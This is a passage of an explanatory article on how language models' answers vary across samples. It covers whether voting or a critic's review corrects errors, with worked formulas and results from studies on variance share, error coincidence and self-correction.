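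This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes scattered answers. A blog post titled *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long argument may be able to justify more of the options than a short one, whichever model writes it. A model might also write more when it is undecided. When Hägele and colleagues allowed models more reasoning, accuracy improved and the variance share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length scattered the answers, the share should have risen.

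Hägele and colleagues call their result for reasoning length their most robust finding, but describe the relationship with model size as inconsistent. On the MMLU questions that needed the least reasoning, the share of error due to variance was lower in larger Qwen3 models than in smaller ones. On those that needed the most, the share stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. It also rose on the hardest questions for Gemma 3 models, but not for Llama 3 models.

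*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, another blog post, objects that a nearly perfect model can have a high variance share. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has hardly any error, but almost all of it is variance. In a reply, one of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead.

### Averaging o4-mini's answers

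Hägele and colleagues also tested whether combining samples removes the variance. They asked o4-mini each GPQA question 320 times and had it give a probability for every option. They then averaged the probabilities over groups of up to 32 samples and compared ten groups of the same size.

The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of samples averaged, as theory predicts. The bias stayed the same under the Brier score, which is the sum over the options of the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the truth. Under the logarithmic measure, the bias fell slightly, which the paper attributes to an adjustment that prevents logarithms of zero.

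Suppose a question has two options, and a model gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 in half of its samples and 0.3 in the other half. The average is 0.6, so the squared bias is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. Each sample is 0.3 away from the average on both options, so the variance is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18.

| Samples averaged | Squared bias | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.180 | 36% |
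| 4 | 0.32 | 0.045 | 12% |
| 32 | 0.32 | 0.006 | 2% |

Almost all of the remaining error is bias. As in Friedman's example, a program that picks the option with the highest average probability will still answer correctly despite this bias, as long as the correct option's average is above one half. The fall in variance therefore doesn't show how often averaging would correct o4-mini's final answers.

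### What happens when each sample is a single letter

In the tests of model size, each sample was one letter instead of a set of probabilities. Graham and colleagues showed that the formula behaves unexpectedly with such samples. If a sample is "B", B gets a probability of 1 and the other options get 0. The researchers replaced each 0 with 10⁻¹² because the logarithm of zero is infinite.

The formula measures bias from the geometric mean of the samples, which involves multiplying their probabilities together. Every sample that chooses another option multiplies an option's score by that tiny number, so even a small lead in votes becomes a large lead in the mean. If nine samples split four, three and two, the leading answer gets about 95 percent of the probability. If *m* is the share of samples that give the most common answer and *p* the share that give the correct one, then for a single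 question

variance share ≈ (1 − *m*) / (1 − *p*).

When the most common answer is correct, *m* equals *p* and the variance share is 1, however rarely the model errs. Graham and colleagues ran the original code on made-up sets of nine samples:

| Nine samples | Variance share |
|---|---|
| Eight correct, one wrong | 1.000 |
| One correct, eight with the same wrong answer | 0.125 |
| Four correct, three with one wrong answer, two with another | 0.997 |
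| Three correct, three with one wrong answer, three with another | 0.940 |

The scores in the first two rows make sense as a measure of whether voting would fix the errors on a question. A vote removes the one error in the first row, but in the second it selects the wrong answer that the model gave eight times. The scores are misleading as a measure of how erratic the model is, because the model gives the same answer eight times out of nine in both rows.

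Even as a guide to voting, the variance share of a question is useful only for whether it equals 1 or is lower. In the earlier made-up question, where 40 percent of samples are correct and 50 percent give the same wrong answer, the variance share is 0.5/0.6, or 83 percent, but a large vote returns the wrong answer. So a variance share of 83 percent on a benchmark doesn't mean that voting would remove 83 percent of the errors.

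The formula can also make a model look more erratic when it has become more stable. Suppose a small model answers 100 questions. It gets 20 wrong in every sample, gets another 20 right in 80 percent of samples, and always gets the rest right. It averages 20 + 4 = 24 errors per run, and 4 of them come from variance, so its variance share is 17 percent. A larger model gets only 2 questions wrong every time and gets the 20 variable ones right in 90 percent of samples. It averages 2 + 2 = 4 errors, so its variance share is 50 percent. That is three times the small model's share, even though the larger model departs from its usual answer half as often.

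Graham and colleagues reanalysed the original samples from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families with four other measures:

- the entropy of the answers
- how often two samples disagree
- how often a sample differs from the model's most common answer
- how often the model errs on a question that it usually gets right

On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four measures were lower for the largest model in each family than for the smallest, but the original measure was higher for the largest model in two of the three families. The four measures also fell with model size on GPQA, on the full set and on its hardest fifth. The larger models were therefore less erratic, even where variance made up a larger share of their errors.

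This criticism is less damaging to the finding about reasoning length. The formula tends to give a higher share when accuracy improves, but accuracy was lower on the questions with longer reasoning. Hägele and colleagues also found that the variance itself rose faster than the bias on these questions. Their main results for Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini used stated probabilities instead of single letters.

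### The same model with and without reasoning

Reasoning models usually differ from ordinary ones in their training data and methods as well. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which can each answer with or without a chain of reasoning using the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The study also included four other models for comparison. Counting the two modes of each Qwen3 model separately, eight models answered each of 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times, for a total of 74,944 samples.

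Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If a model gives *n* wrong answers, and *nₐ* of them are the answer *a*, this chance is

*C* = Σ *nₐ*(*nₐ* − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)), summed over the wrong answers.

Suppose two of eight samples are correct and the other six give the answers 12, 12, 12, 12, 15 and 20. There are 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs of wrong samples, and 4 × 3 = 12 of them match, so *C* is 0.4. It would be 0 if all six wrong answers differed and 1 if they were all the same. The study averaged *C* over problems with at least two wrong samples.

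| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC (competition maths) | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was on. If reasoning had no effect, ten independent comparisons would all show this increase about one time in 1,000. These ten aren't fully independent, because they come from only two models. Only six of the ten differences were statistically significant individually.

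Reasoning also made the models more accurate, which could distort the comparison. On MATH-500, the 8B model had at least two wrong samples on 25 problems with reasoning and 117 without, and the 25 were probably harder. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis using only problems on which both modes produced at least two errors. Wrong answers were still more likely to coincide when the models used reasoning in all nine usable comparisons, and the median increase in probability was 0.124, compared with 0.133 in the original analysis. The tenth comparison had only seven such problems, too few to use.

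The rise on GPQA and MMLU-Pro is harder to interpret because some of the agreement on multiple-choice questions comes from the position of the options. Althoubi argues that a letter preference can't explain the difference, since the weights and the options are the same in both modes. But the same weights could produce a stronger preference in one mode than in the other. Shuffling the options would test this. Letter preferences can't be the cause on the maths benchmarks, which have no options.

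### Why more similar errors didn't make voting less useful

Voting should work less well when wrong answers are more similar, but reasoning also leaves fewer questions where the similarity matters. If at least half of a model's samples are correct, the right answer almost always wins, however the wrong ones are distributed. Across the ten comparisons, Althoubi found that fewer than half of the samples were correct on an average of 36.9 percent of problems without reasoning and 13.6 percent with it. The share fell in every comparison, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.5.

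The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, an eight-sample vote removed about 25 percent of single-sample errors, both for the four models that reasoned and for the four that didn't. On the other benchmarks, it removed 16 percent with reasoning and 9 percent without.

When a minority of the samples were correct, voting still produced the right answer 9.8 percent of the time with reasoning and 14.4 percent without. The lower rate with reasoning would be expected if similar errors make voting harder, but the difference could be due to chance.

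Reasoning corrected many errors that voting couldn't. On AIME, it raised the 8B model's single-sample accuracy from 19 to 72 percent. For models that didn't reason, voting over eight samples raised AIME accuracy by only 4.7 points on average. The 8B model also used about two and a half times as many tokens for eight solutions without reasoning as for one solution with reasoning.

### Weighting votes by confidence

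Althoubi then tested seven ways to improve voting by giving more weight to confident samples. Six used a single signal each, such as the probability of the answer's tokens, the length of the solution or a probe of the model's hidden states. The seventh combined all six signals. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark was significantly better than a plain vote after correction for the number of tests. Before the correction, five had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

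Weighted and plain votes gave the same answer in 98.5 percent of cases. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3 percent of the time, but many of the 280 tests had too few differing answers to detect a small benefit. The study also didn't cover methods that discard samples, or Iwase and colleagues' method of restarting each solution partway through, which adds new information instead of relying on the confidence of the original samples.

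Answer probability, one of the signals, changed direction when Qwen3-8B used reasoning. Without reasoning, the combined method gave more weight to samples with a higher answer probability. With reasoning, it gave them less, because a higher probability was then a sign of error. A weighting rule developed for one mode can therefore make results worse in the other.

### Whether the findings conflict

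Wrong answers can become more alike while the variance share rises. The following made-up example uses a large number of samples for one question and the formula for single-letter answers:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answers | Chance that two wrong answers coincide | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 20% | 40%, 20%, 20% | 38% | 75% |
| Reasoning on | 60% | 30%, 10% | 63% | 100% |

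With reasoning on, the wrong answers are more concentrated, but the correct answer has become the most common one. Voting now selects it, so the formula counts all the remaining error as variance. The chance that two wrong answers match can't show which answer would win the vote, because it leaves out the correct samples.

The studies also compare different things. Althoubi turned reasoning on or off for the same questions, whereas Hägele and colleagues compared samples with longer and shorter reasoning, mostly from models that were already reasoning. A model's wrong answers can be more concentrated when it reasons than when it doesn't, yet more scattered on the questions it reasons about longest. Althoubi also cites an experiment in which Ghosal and colleagues made models keep reasoning past the point where they would normally stop, and the answers became more varied and less accurate. The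 effect of reasoning therefore depends on how much there is and why the model produces it.

The evidence on model size is harder to reconcile. Tan and colleagues found that self-consistent errors persist as models grow while other errors become rarer, which fits the lower disagreement in larger models. But that pattern should reduce the share of error due to variance, and this share rose on the hardest MMLU questions in two model families. Tan and colleagues tested short factual questions, so repeated errors may persist more in recall than in reasoning.

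Long tasks can also produce errors that repeat across runs. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) studied votes over multi-step plans for using software tools. With Qwen3.5-9B, a wrong plan beat an available correct one on 25 tasks, and on 24 of them the same wrong plan won again in an independent run. Many of the winning plans had a valid structure but used the wrong tool or connected two steps incorrectly.

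### Evidence from newer models

The arithmetic of averaging and the flaw in the variance share apply to any model, but the experimental trends may not. Althoubi used open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the results on size also come from open models. The finding about reasoning length is based partly on leading commercial models, but those came out in the first half of 2025.

Newer models give very stable answers when a question is clear. Graham and colleagues asked 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models, up to Claude Fable 5, 175 clear questions 20 times each, including whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible on 71 to 94 percent of the questions. The test measures contradictions, not errors, so a model could score well by repeating the same bad advice.

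*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested somewhat older models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 98 to 99 percent right with one sample, and voting over five samples had no meaningful effect. With so few errors left, voting could have added only one or two points. Turning off reasoning, which was possible for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, lowered accuracy by up to 8 points.

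Results vary much more on difficult tasks. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) gives recent models' success rates on financial audit tasks over eight runs. These rates let us calculate how many tasks each model passed in every run, some runs or none. The last column shows how many of each model's failed runs were on tasks it never passed.

| Model | Always passed | Sometimes passed | Never passed | Failed runs on tasks never passed |
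|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 43% | 13% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31% | 51% | 18% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 63% | 24% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18% | 26% | 56% | 78% |

For the first three models, roughly half of the failures were on tasks that the same model passed in at least one of its eight runs. Some of these failures may still be systematic, because a model that passes only once may make the same mistake in most of the other runs. A model that fails all eight runs may have made different mistakes in different runs.

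The mix is similar in research-level mathematics. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026) collected 100 questions with known answers and ran three models 20 times on each. GPT-5.5 was right in 52 percent of runs and solved 75 questions at least once, so nearly half of its failures were on questions it sometimes solved. Many of these failures were runs that ended without an answer, which a vote can ignore. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 44 questions at least once, but it solved 19 of them in at most three of the 20 runs. A vote would get those 19 right only if the wrong answers were widely scattered.

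In September 2026, Stump and colleagues gave newer models one attempt at each of 100 questions. GPT-6 Astra solved 91, but one attempt per question isn't enough to tell which of its nine failures were random. There were four questions that no newer model solved, but weaker models had already solved two of them when they had 20 attempts.

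## When a second look improves an answer

Voting keeps any mistake that most samples share, but a critic judges one answer at a time. If judging an answer is easier than producing it, the critic can reject a wrong answer that the generator gives most of the time, even when both are the same model.

### Why checking can be easier than solving

Solving a hard Sudoku may take a long search, but checking a completed grid only requires confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 and that the printed clues are unchanged. Solving *x*³ − 2*x*² − 5*x* + 6 = 0 also takes some work, but you can check the answer *x* = 3 by calculating 27 − 18 − 15 + 6 = 0.

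A check only catches the mistakes it tests for. In the problem about Janet's ducks, the wrong answer of $14 came from multiplying seven eggs by $2. Repeating that multiplication gives $14 again, but checking the answer against the rest of the problem reveals the error. If Janet earned $14, she sold seven eggs. Adding the three she ate and the four she baked with makes 14 eggs, but the ducks laid 16.

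When a model gets an obscure fact wrong, such as the birthday of a little-known chemist, nothing in the question contradicts the answer. A critic can identify the error only if it has learned the correct date.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared nine sets of tasks using 37 models. Critics helped most on Sudoku, 3SAT (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions) and two sets of maths problems. They helped less on matrix multiplication and on questions that need scientific or everyday knowledge. A matrix product does have a quick check, although the paper says it doesn't. We can test whether *AB* = *C* by picking a random vector *x* and comparing *A*(*Bx*) with *Cx*, which takes far fewer operations than multiplying the matrices again. A task can therefore have an easy check that models don't use.

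### Calculating the change in accuracy

Whether a review helps depends on how often it repairs wrong answers and how often it spoils correct ones. Let *p* be the accuracy before the review. The critic catches a share *c* of the wrong answers, and the revision repairs a share *r* of those. The critic also raises false alarms on a share *f* of the correct answers, and a share *h* of those end up wrong. Then

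change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*cr* − *pfh*.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 70 are correct, and half of its errors are random slips.

| | Answers | Flagged by the critic | Changed by the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 3.5 (5%) | 0.7 become wrong (20%) |
| Random slips | 15 | 12 (80%) | 8.4 become correct (70%) |
| Systematic errors | 15 | 1.5 (10%) | 0.15 become correct (10%) |

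Accuracy rises to 70 − 0.7 + 8.4 + 0.15, or about 77.9 percent. If all 30 errors are systematic, the review corrects only 0.3 of them and still turns 0.7 correct answers wrong, so accuracy falls to 69.6 percent.

Slips are easier to repair because a new attempt often succeeds, whereas a new attempt after a systematic error tends to repeat the mistake unless the criticism steers the model away from it. The low catch rate for systematic errors is based on the assumption that the critic makes the same mistake as the generator, which may not hold when the answer is easy to check. If the critic caught 80 percent of the 30 systematic errors and the revision repaired 30 percent of those caught, accuracy would rise to 76.5 percent, whereas a vote over many samples would repair none of the 30.

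Besides the starting accuracy, the formula uses only the repair rate *a* = *cr* and the damage rate *b* = *fh*. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) measured both rates for 29 open-weights models. Two Llama models from Meta had the same repair rate but opposite results. BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts.

| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
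|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before review | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Wrong answers repaired | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Correct answers spoiled | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Accuracy after review | 43.0% | 88.2% |

The smaller model changed a much larger share of its correct answers to wrong ones, but it had few correct answers to begin with, so it still improved overall. The larger model started with so many correct answers that it lost more by changing a small share of them than it gained by fixing wrong ones. The smaller model also started far below the score it can reach on GSM8K when it writes out its steps, so part of its gain may only make up for a poor first attempt.

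### Verifier gain

A program can also use a critic as a filter, drawing new answers until the critic accepts one. To measure the benefit, Lu and colleagues define verifier gain as the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the generator's accuracy:

verifier gain = *p*(1 − *f*) / [*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)] − *p*.

In the example with 15 slips and 15 systematic errors, the critic accepts 66.5 correct answers and 16.5 wrong ones. This raises accuracy from 70 percent across all answers to 80.1 percent among the accepted ones, a gain of 10.1 points. If all 30 errors are systematic, the gain is only 1.1 points.

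A critic's accuracy can be misleading. If the generator is right 90 percent of the time, a critic that accepts everything is also right 90 percent of the time, but its verifier gain is zero. The gain is positive only if the critic accepts a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones.

Verifier gain can overstate what resampling achieves. Suppose a model always answers one question correctly and answers another correctly 1 percent of the time, for an average accuracy of 50.5 percent. The critic accepts every correct answer and 10 percent of the wrong ones. About 91 percent of the accepted answers are then correct, so the verifier gain is about 41 points. But a program that keeps sampling until the critic accepts an answer gets the second question right only 9 percent of the time, which raises average accuracy to about 55 percent, a gain of 4 points. Verifier gain is larger because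 the critic rejects most answers to the second question, so that question counts for little among the accepted answers. The larger figure would be the relevant one if the program could leave questions unanswered.

In Lu and colleagues' tests, verifier gain still predicted fairly well which generator-critic pairs would benefit most from resampling. It predicted this better with up to ten attempts per problem than with three.

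Filtering can also overturn a wrong majority. In the earlier made-up question, 40 percent of samples are correct and 50 percent give the same wrong answer. If the program counts only accepted samples and the critic has a 5 percent false alarm rate, the correct answer wins a large vote if

0.4 × 0.95 > 0.5 × (false acceptance rate for that wrong answer).

The critic therefore only has to reject slightly more than 24 percent of the samples with the most common wrong answer. The result depends on how often it rejects that particular answer, which it may be especially likely to accept.

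### The 2023 experiments

Huang and colleagues tested self-critique on its own and then with the answer key used to decide when to stop revising, as in some earlier experiments. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Tests with the key allowed up to two rounds of revision.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Two reviews, no key | Reviews with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
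| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

Every score rose with the answer key and fell without it. The GPT-4 tests used only 200 questions per benchmark, and the HotpotQA tests used 100, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

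The answer key can produce large gains without self-critique. CommonsenseQA has five options per question. Suppose a program starts with GPT-3.5's answers and, whenever the key marks one wrong, picks one of the remaining options at random. After two rounds it would score about 88 percent, nearly as much as GPT-3.5 did when it reviewed its own answers.

GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA probably fell so sharply without the answer key largely because the prompt told it to find problems with its answer. *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the model correctly answered that a snake in tall grass would be in a field. Told to find problems with this answer, the model noted that snakes also live in other places and switched to "tropical forest". It kept "field" when a neutral prompt asked it to verify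 whether the answer was the most appropriate one.

Liu and colleagues tested the same version of GPT-3.5 as Huang and colleagues, using neutral prompts and a temperature of zero. When the model's first answer included reasoning, a second look raised its accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 75.92 percent to between 76.00 and 76.49 percent, or one to seven more correct answers out of 1,221. Neutral wording thus prevented most of the damage but raised accuracy very little. The gain was larger when the critic gave its reasons before its verdict.

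A review prompt can also help just because it contains instructions that the first prompt should have included. When Huang and colleagues reran the original prompts for a constrained writing task from the Self-Refine paper, self-critique raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1 percent. When they put the full requirements in the first prompt, the model's first answers scored 81.8 percent, and self-critique lowered the score to 75.1 percent.

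Voting also did better than debate, in which copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers, when both used the same number of responses. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate the GSM8K problems. After nine responses, the debate answered 83.0 percent correctly, while a vote over nine independent samples reached 88.2 percent. A vote over only three samples reached 82.5 percent. Two rounds of self-critique, which take five calls, scored 74.7 percent with a slightly later version of the model.

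### Finding a mistake and fixing it

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested separately whether models could find mistakes and whether they could fix them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions from PaLM 2, a Google model, to five tasks, including sorting words and tracking objects as people swap them. For four of the tasks, people without special expertise marked the first mistake in each solution, and they agreed with one another almost perfectly. A program did most of the marking for the fifth.

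GPT-4, the best model at finding the mistakes, located the mistake or correctly reported that there was none in 52.9 percent of the solutions. Asking for a judgment on every step caught more mistakes but also raised more false alarms, since each judgment is another chance to object to a correct step.

To test correction, the researchers gave a program the location of the first mistake in a solution. The program kept the earlier steps, had PaLM 2 rewrite the faulty step at a temperature of 1, and let the model finish the solution. PaLM 2 often wrote the same faulty step again, so the program sampled up to eight versions and looked for one that differed from the original. Because it had the location, the program could reject the step PaLM 2 was most likely to write, which a vote among versions of that step might have kept.

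Rewriting the faulty step corrected 18 to 44 percent of the wrong answers, depending on the task, while rewriting a randomly chosen step corrected only 5 to 22 percent. Rewriting the faulty step also made up to 11 percent of the correct answers wrong, because a solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer. For example, one solution left a word out of a sorted list halfway through but included it in the final answer.

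On the object-tracking task, revision corrected 43.9 percent of the wrong answers and made 6.7 percent of the correct answers wrong. Tyen and colleagues calculate that these rates would raise an accuracy of 50 percent to 68.6 percent but lower an accuracy of 99 percent to 92.8 percent. The 6.7 percent figure is uncertain because it comes from only three of 45 correct answers. In simulations with less reliable information about where the mistake was, the corrections began to outweigh the damage on most tasks when the location was right about 60 to 70 percent of the time. GPT-4 located mistakes less accurately than that.

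Finding mistakes remained hard for later models. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to find the first wrong step in a maths solution even when they were also given a correct solution. A critic that knows the answer can recognise that a solution is wrong and still be unable to locate the error.

### What newer models can review

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, June 2026) reported clear gains on some tasks when models reviewed their own answers without an answer key. SAT, a broader form of 3SAT, was the easiest task to check. Review removed an average of 66 percent of five models' errors on it and raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 97 to 100 percent. Results on other tasks were mixed. The table shows the results for Claude Haiku 4.5, with repair and damage rates calculated from the published results. BBEH is a set of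 hard reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions.

| Benchmark | Before | After | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| BBEH, open answers | 28.8% | 31.9% | 14% | 24% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% |

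On a second look at Humanity's Last Exam, the model changed three quarters of its correct answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy rose only because nearly all of its first answers were wrong, so correcting even a small share of them outweighed the losses. This looks more like guessing again than recognising mistakes.

Across the BBEH tasks, gains were larger where other language models had rated the answers easier to check, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Stav and colleagues didn't compare review with a vote over the same number of samples, so the results don't show which uses the extra computing better. A short program can also check SAT answers without error, so the models' success is most useful as evidence about tasks whose conditions are equally explicit but too informal for a program to test.

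Zhang's larger survey from September 2026 found that review still often lowers accuracy. It did so for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. In a separate BoolQ experiment with 11 models, all five review prompts lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. A score can also stay the same because review changes few answers, not because repairs and damage balance out. OLMo-3-7B got 533 GSM8K problems right both before and after review because the procedure kept its first answer nearly every time.

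### Training models to correct themselves

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to revise its solutions to competition maths problems. Before the model was trained to self-correct, revision lowered its accuracy from 52.6 to 41.4 percent. Its answers went from wrong to right on 4.6 percent of the problems and from right to wrong on 15.8 percent.

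The researchers first tried training it to imitate examples of good revisions. Using its own successful repairs as examples slightly increased the loss, to 14.2 points. Adding examples in which a correct answer stayed correct produced a gain of 0.4 points instead. Training on a different set, which paired wrong solutions with correct ones, produced a gain of 1.8 points. When the researchers added pairs of correct solutions to that set, the trained model neither repaired nor spoiled any answers.

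Kumar and colleagues identify two reasons why imitation failed. A model can learn to write a better first answer and then leave it unchanged. It can also learn to correct the mistakes in its training examples without learning to correct its own, which change as the model is trained.

The SCoRe method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for good results on its own attempts. It first rewards correct second answers while keeping the first answers close to the original model's, so the model can't succeed merely by improving its first answer. It then rewards both answers, with a bonus when the second improves on the first.

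In one example, the trained model had to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first calculated the product correctly as 192 but gave the remainder as 1. On review, it replaced 8 with its remainder, 1, and reached 4 × 6 × 1 = 24, which leaves the correct remainder of 3.

The paper reports that SCoRe improved self-correction by 15.6 points on these problems. Before training, reviewing its answers lowered the model's score by 11.2 points, and after training it raised the score by about 4.4. Most of the improvement came from eliminating that loss. When the final answer was chosen by voting, using some of the samples for revisions also worked better than using them all for independent answers.

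### Reasoning models that check as they write

*First Try Matters* split reasoning models' solutions at the first complete answer to measure that answer's accuracy separately from the effect of later checks. Across eight models and five sets of maths problems, more than 90 percent of the later checks either kept a correct answer or repeated the same wrong one. The text after the first answer took up 17 to 48 percent of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

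Such gains can still matter when few errors remain. Qwen3-8B averaged 80.9 percent accuracy when a program stopped it at its first answer and 84.7 percent when it was left to finish, so the extra text removed about a fifth of the remaining errors. The method counts any correction made before the first complete answer as part of that answer, so it doesn't measure all of the model's self-checking.

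Training on solutions with more checks mainly improved the first answer. In two models, first-answer accuracy averaged 3.75 points higher after training on solutions with six candidate answers than after training on solutions cut off after one. Later checks contributed only another 0.3 points. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on two other models. It raised their first-answer accuracy by 4.6 and 7.7 points, and the contribution of later checks by 0.3 points or less. Adding examples of successful corrections to the training data didn't make models better at correcting themselves.

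Lu and colleagues found that a separate self-review added almost nothing for the Qwen3 and DeepSeek reasoning models. They suggest that these models already check their work while solving the problem, since phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of Qwen3's solutions and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, compared with 1 to 2 percent for older models. But counting phrases doesn't show that the checks were useful, and most of the checks in *First Try Matters* changed nothing. The models may also tend to accept their own mistakes, which would make both the checks within a solution and the separate review less effective.

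### Repeating the review

If one review helps, a program could run another on the revised answer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, model this process by assuming that the repair rate *a* and damage rate *b* are the same in every round. If *pₜ* is the accuracy after *t* rounds, then

*pₜ₊₁* = *pₜ*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *pₜ*)*a*.

Accuracy stops changing when the repairs equal the damage, which happens at

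limit = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

This limit does not depend on the model's starting accuracy, and each round multiplies the distance from it by 1 − *a* − *b*. With the rates for Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, the limit is about 86.5 percent. The model started at 89.3 percent, so further reviews would keep lowering its accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the limit is about 65 percent, well above the 43 percent it reached after one round.

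Yang and colleagues measured both rates in a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions were close for eight models on a range of benchmarks. When they changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy stayed about the same, as the formula predicts.

The prediction can be too optimistic when a model makes both random slips and systematic errors. In the earlier example, the repair rate is 28.5 percent in the first round, mostly because the review repairs slips. The remaining errors are mostly systematic, so the repair rate falls in later rounds. The table compares a prediction that uses the first-round rates throughout with a calculation that keeps the two kinds of question separate. The damage rate is 1 percent for both kinds.

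| Rounds of review | Predicted from the first round | Calculated separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 1 | 77.9% | 77.9% |
| 2 | 83.4% | 81.3% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 84.0% |

### When to stop

The same limit can be used to decide whether to revise an individual answer. Let *q* be the probability that the current answer is correct, *a* the probability that a revision corrects a wrong answer, and *b* the probability that it makes a correct answer wrong. Another revision changes the probability of a correct answer by (1 − *q*)*a* − *qb* on average, so it helps only if *q* is below *a*/(*a* + *b*). Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, built a program that stops revising once *q* reaches this threshold. In their tests the threshold ranged from 29 to 95 percent, so an answer with a 60 percent chance of being correct was worth revising in one setting but not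 in another.

To estimate *q*, the program runs the critic eight times on the same answer. Suppose the answer starts with a 70 percent chance of being correct, and the critic accepts 80 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. If the critic accepts this answer six times out of eight, Bayes' rule raises *q* from 70 to 98.6 percent. This calculation assumes that the verdicts are independent given whether the answer is correct. But if the critic systematically tends to accept this particular wrong answer, running it eight times mostly repeats the mistake, just as voting does.

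Wu and colleagues also ran a stress test on GSM8K with deliberately mismatched prompts. Five forced rounds of revision lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 70.0 to 11.6 percent. With the stopping rule, accuracy was 72.2 percent, which wasn't significantly better than keeping the first answers. In another setting, five forced rounds raised accuracy from 74.0 to 87.5 percent, while the stopping rule raised it only to 84.5 percent because it ended revision too early on some problems.

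A rising acceptance rate isn't a safe reason to continue. In the stress test, the procedure turned a correct answer into a wrong one on 55 percent of the problems, and the critic accepted 24 percent of these revisions by majority vote.

The stopping rule failed when the critic could hardly distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Llama-3-8B accepted correct and wrong answers at rates only 3 percentage points apart, and accuracy fell from 80.3 to 22.3 percent. With a simpler rule, which kept the earlier answer unless the new one received at least five more favourable verdicts out of eight, accuracy fell only to 79.3 percent.

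Zhang used signals from the first attempt, such as the model's confidence, to decide whether to review an answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, reviewing every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8 to 72.3 percent, while selective review raised it to 86.0. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on the causal reasoning test, reviewing every answer raised accuracy from 56.1 to 83.7 percent, and selective review gained nothing. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the records don't establish that the selection rules were tested on entirely separate questions. A developer choosing between these policies would need to grade both the first and revised answers on a sample of questions from the intended task.

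## Why a model accepts its own mistakes

A filter or a stopping rule fails when its critic accepts wrong answers about as readily as correct ones. This often happens when the critic and the generator are the same model. Suppose a model answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney and then approves that answer on review. There are three possible causes, which call for different remedies:

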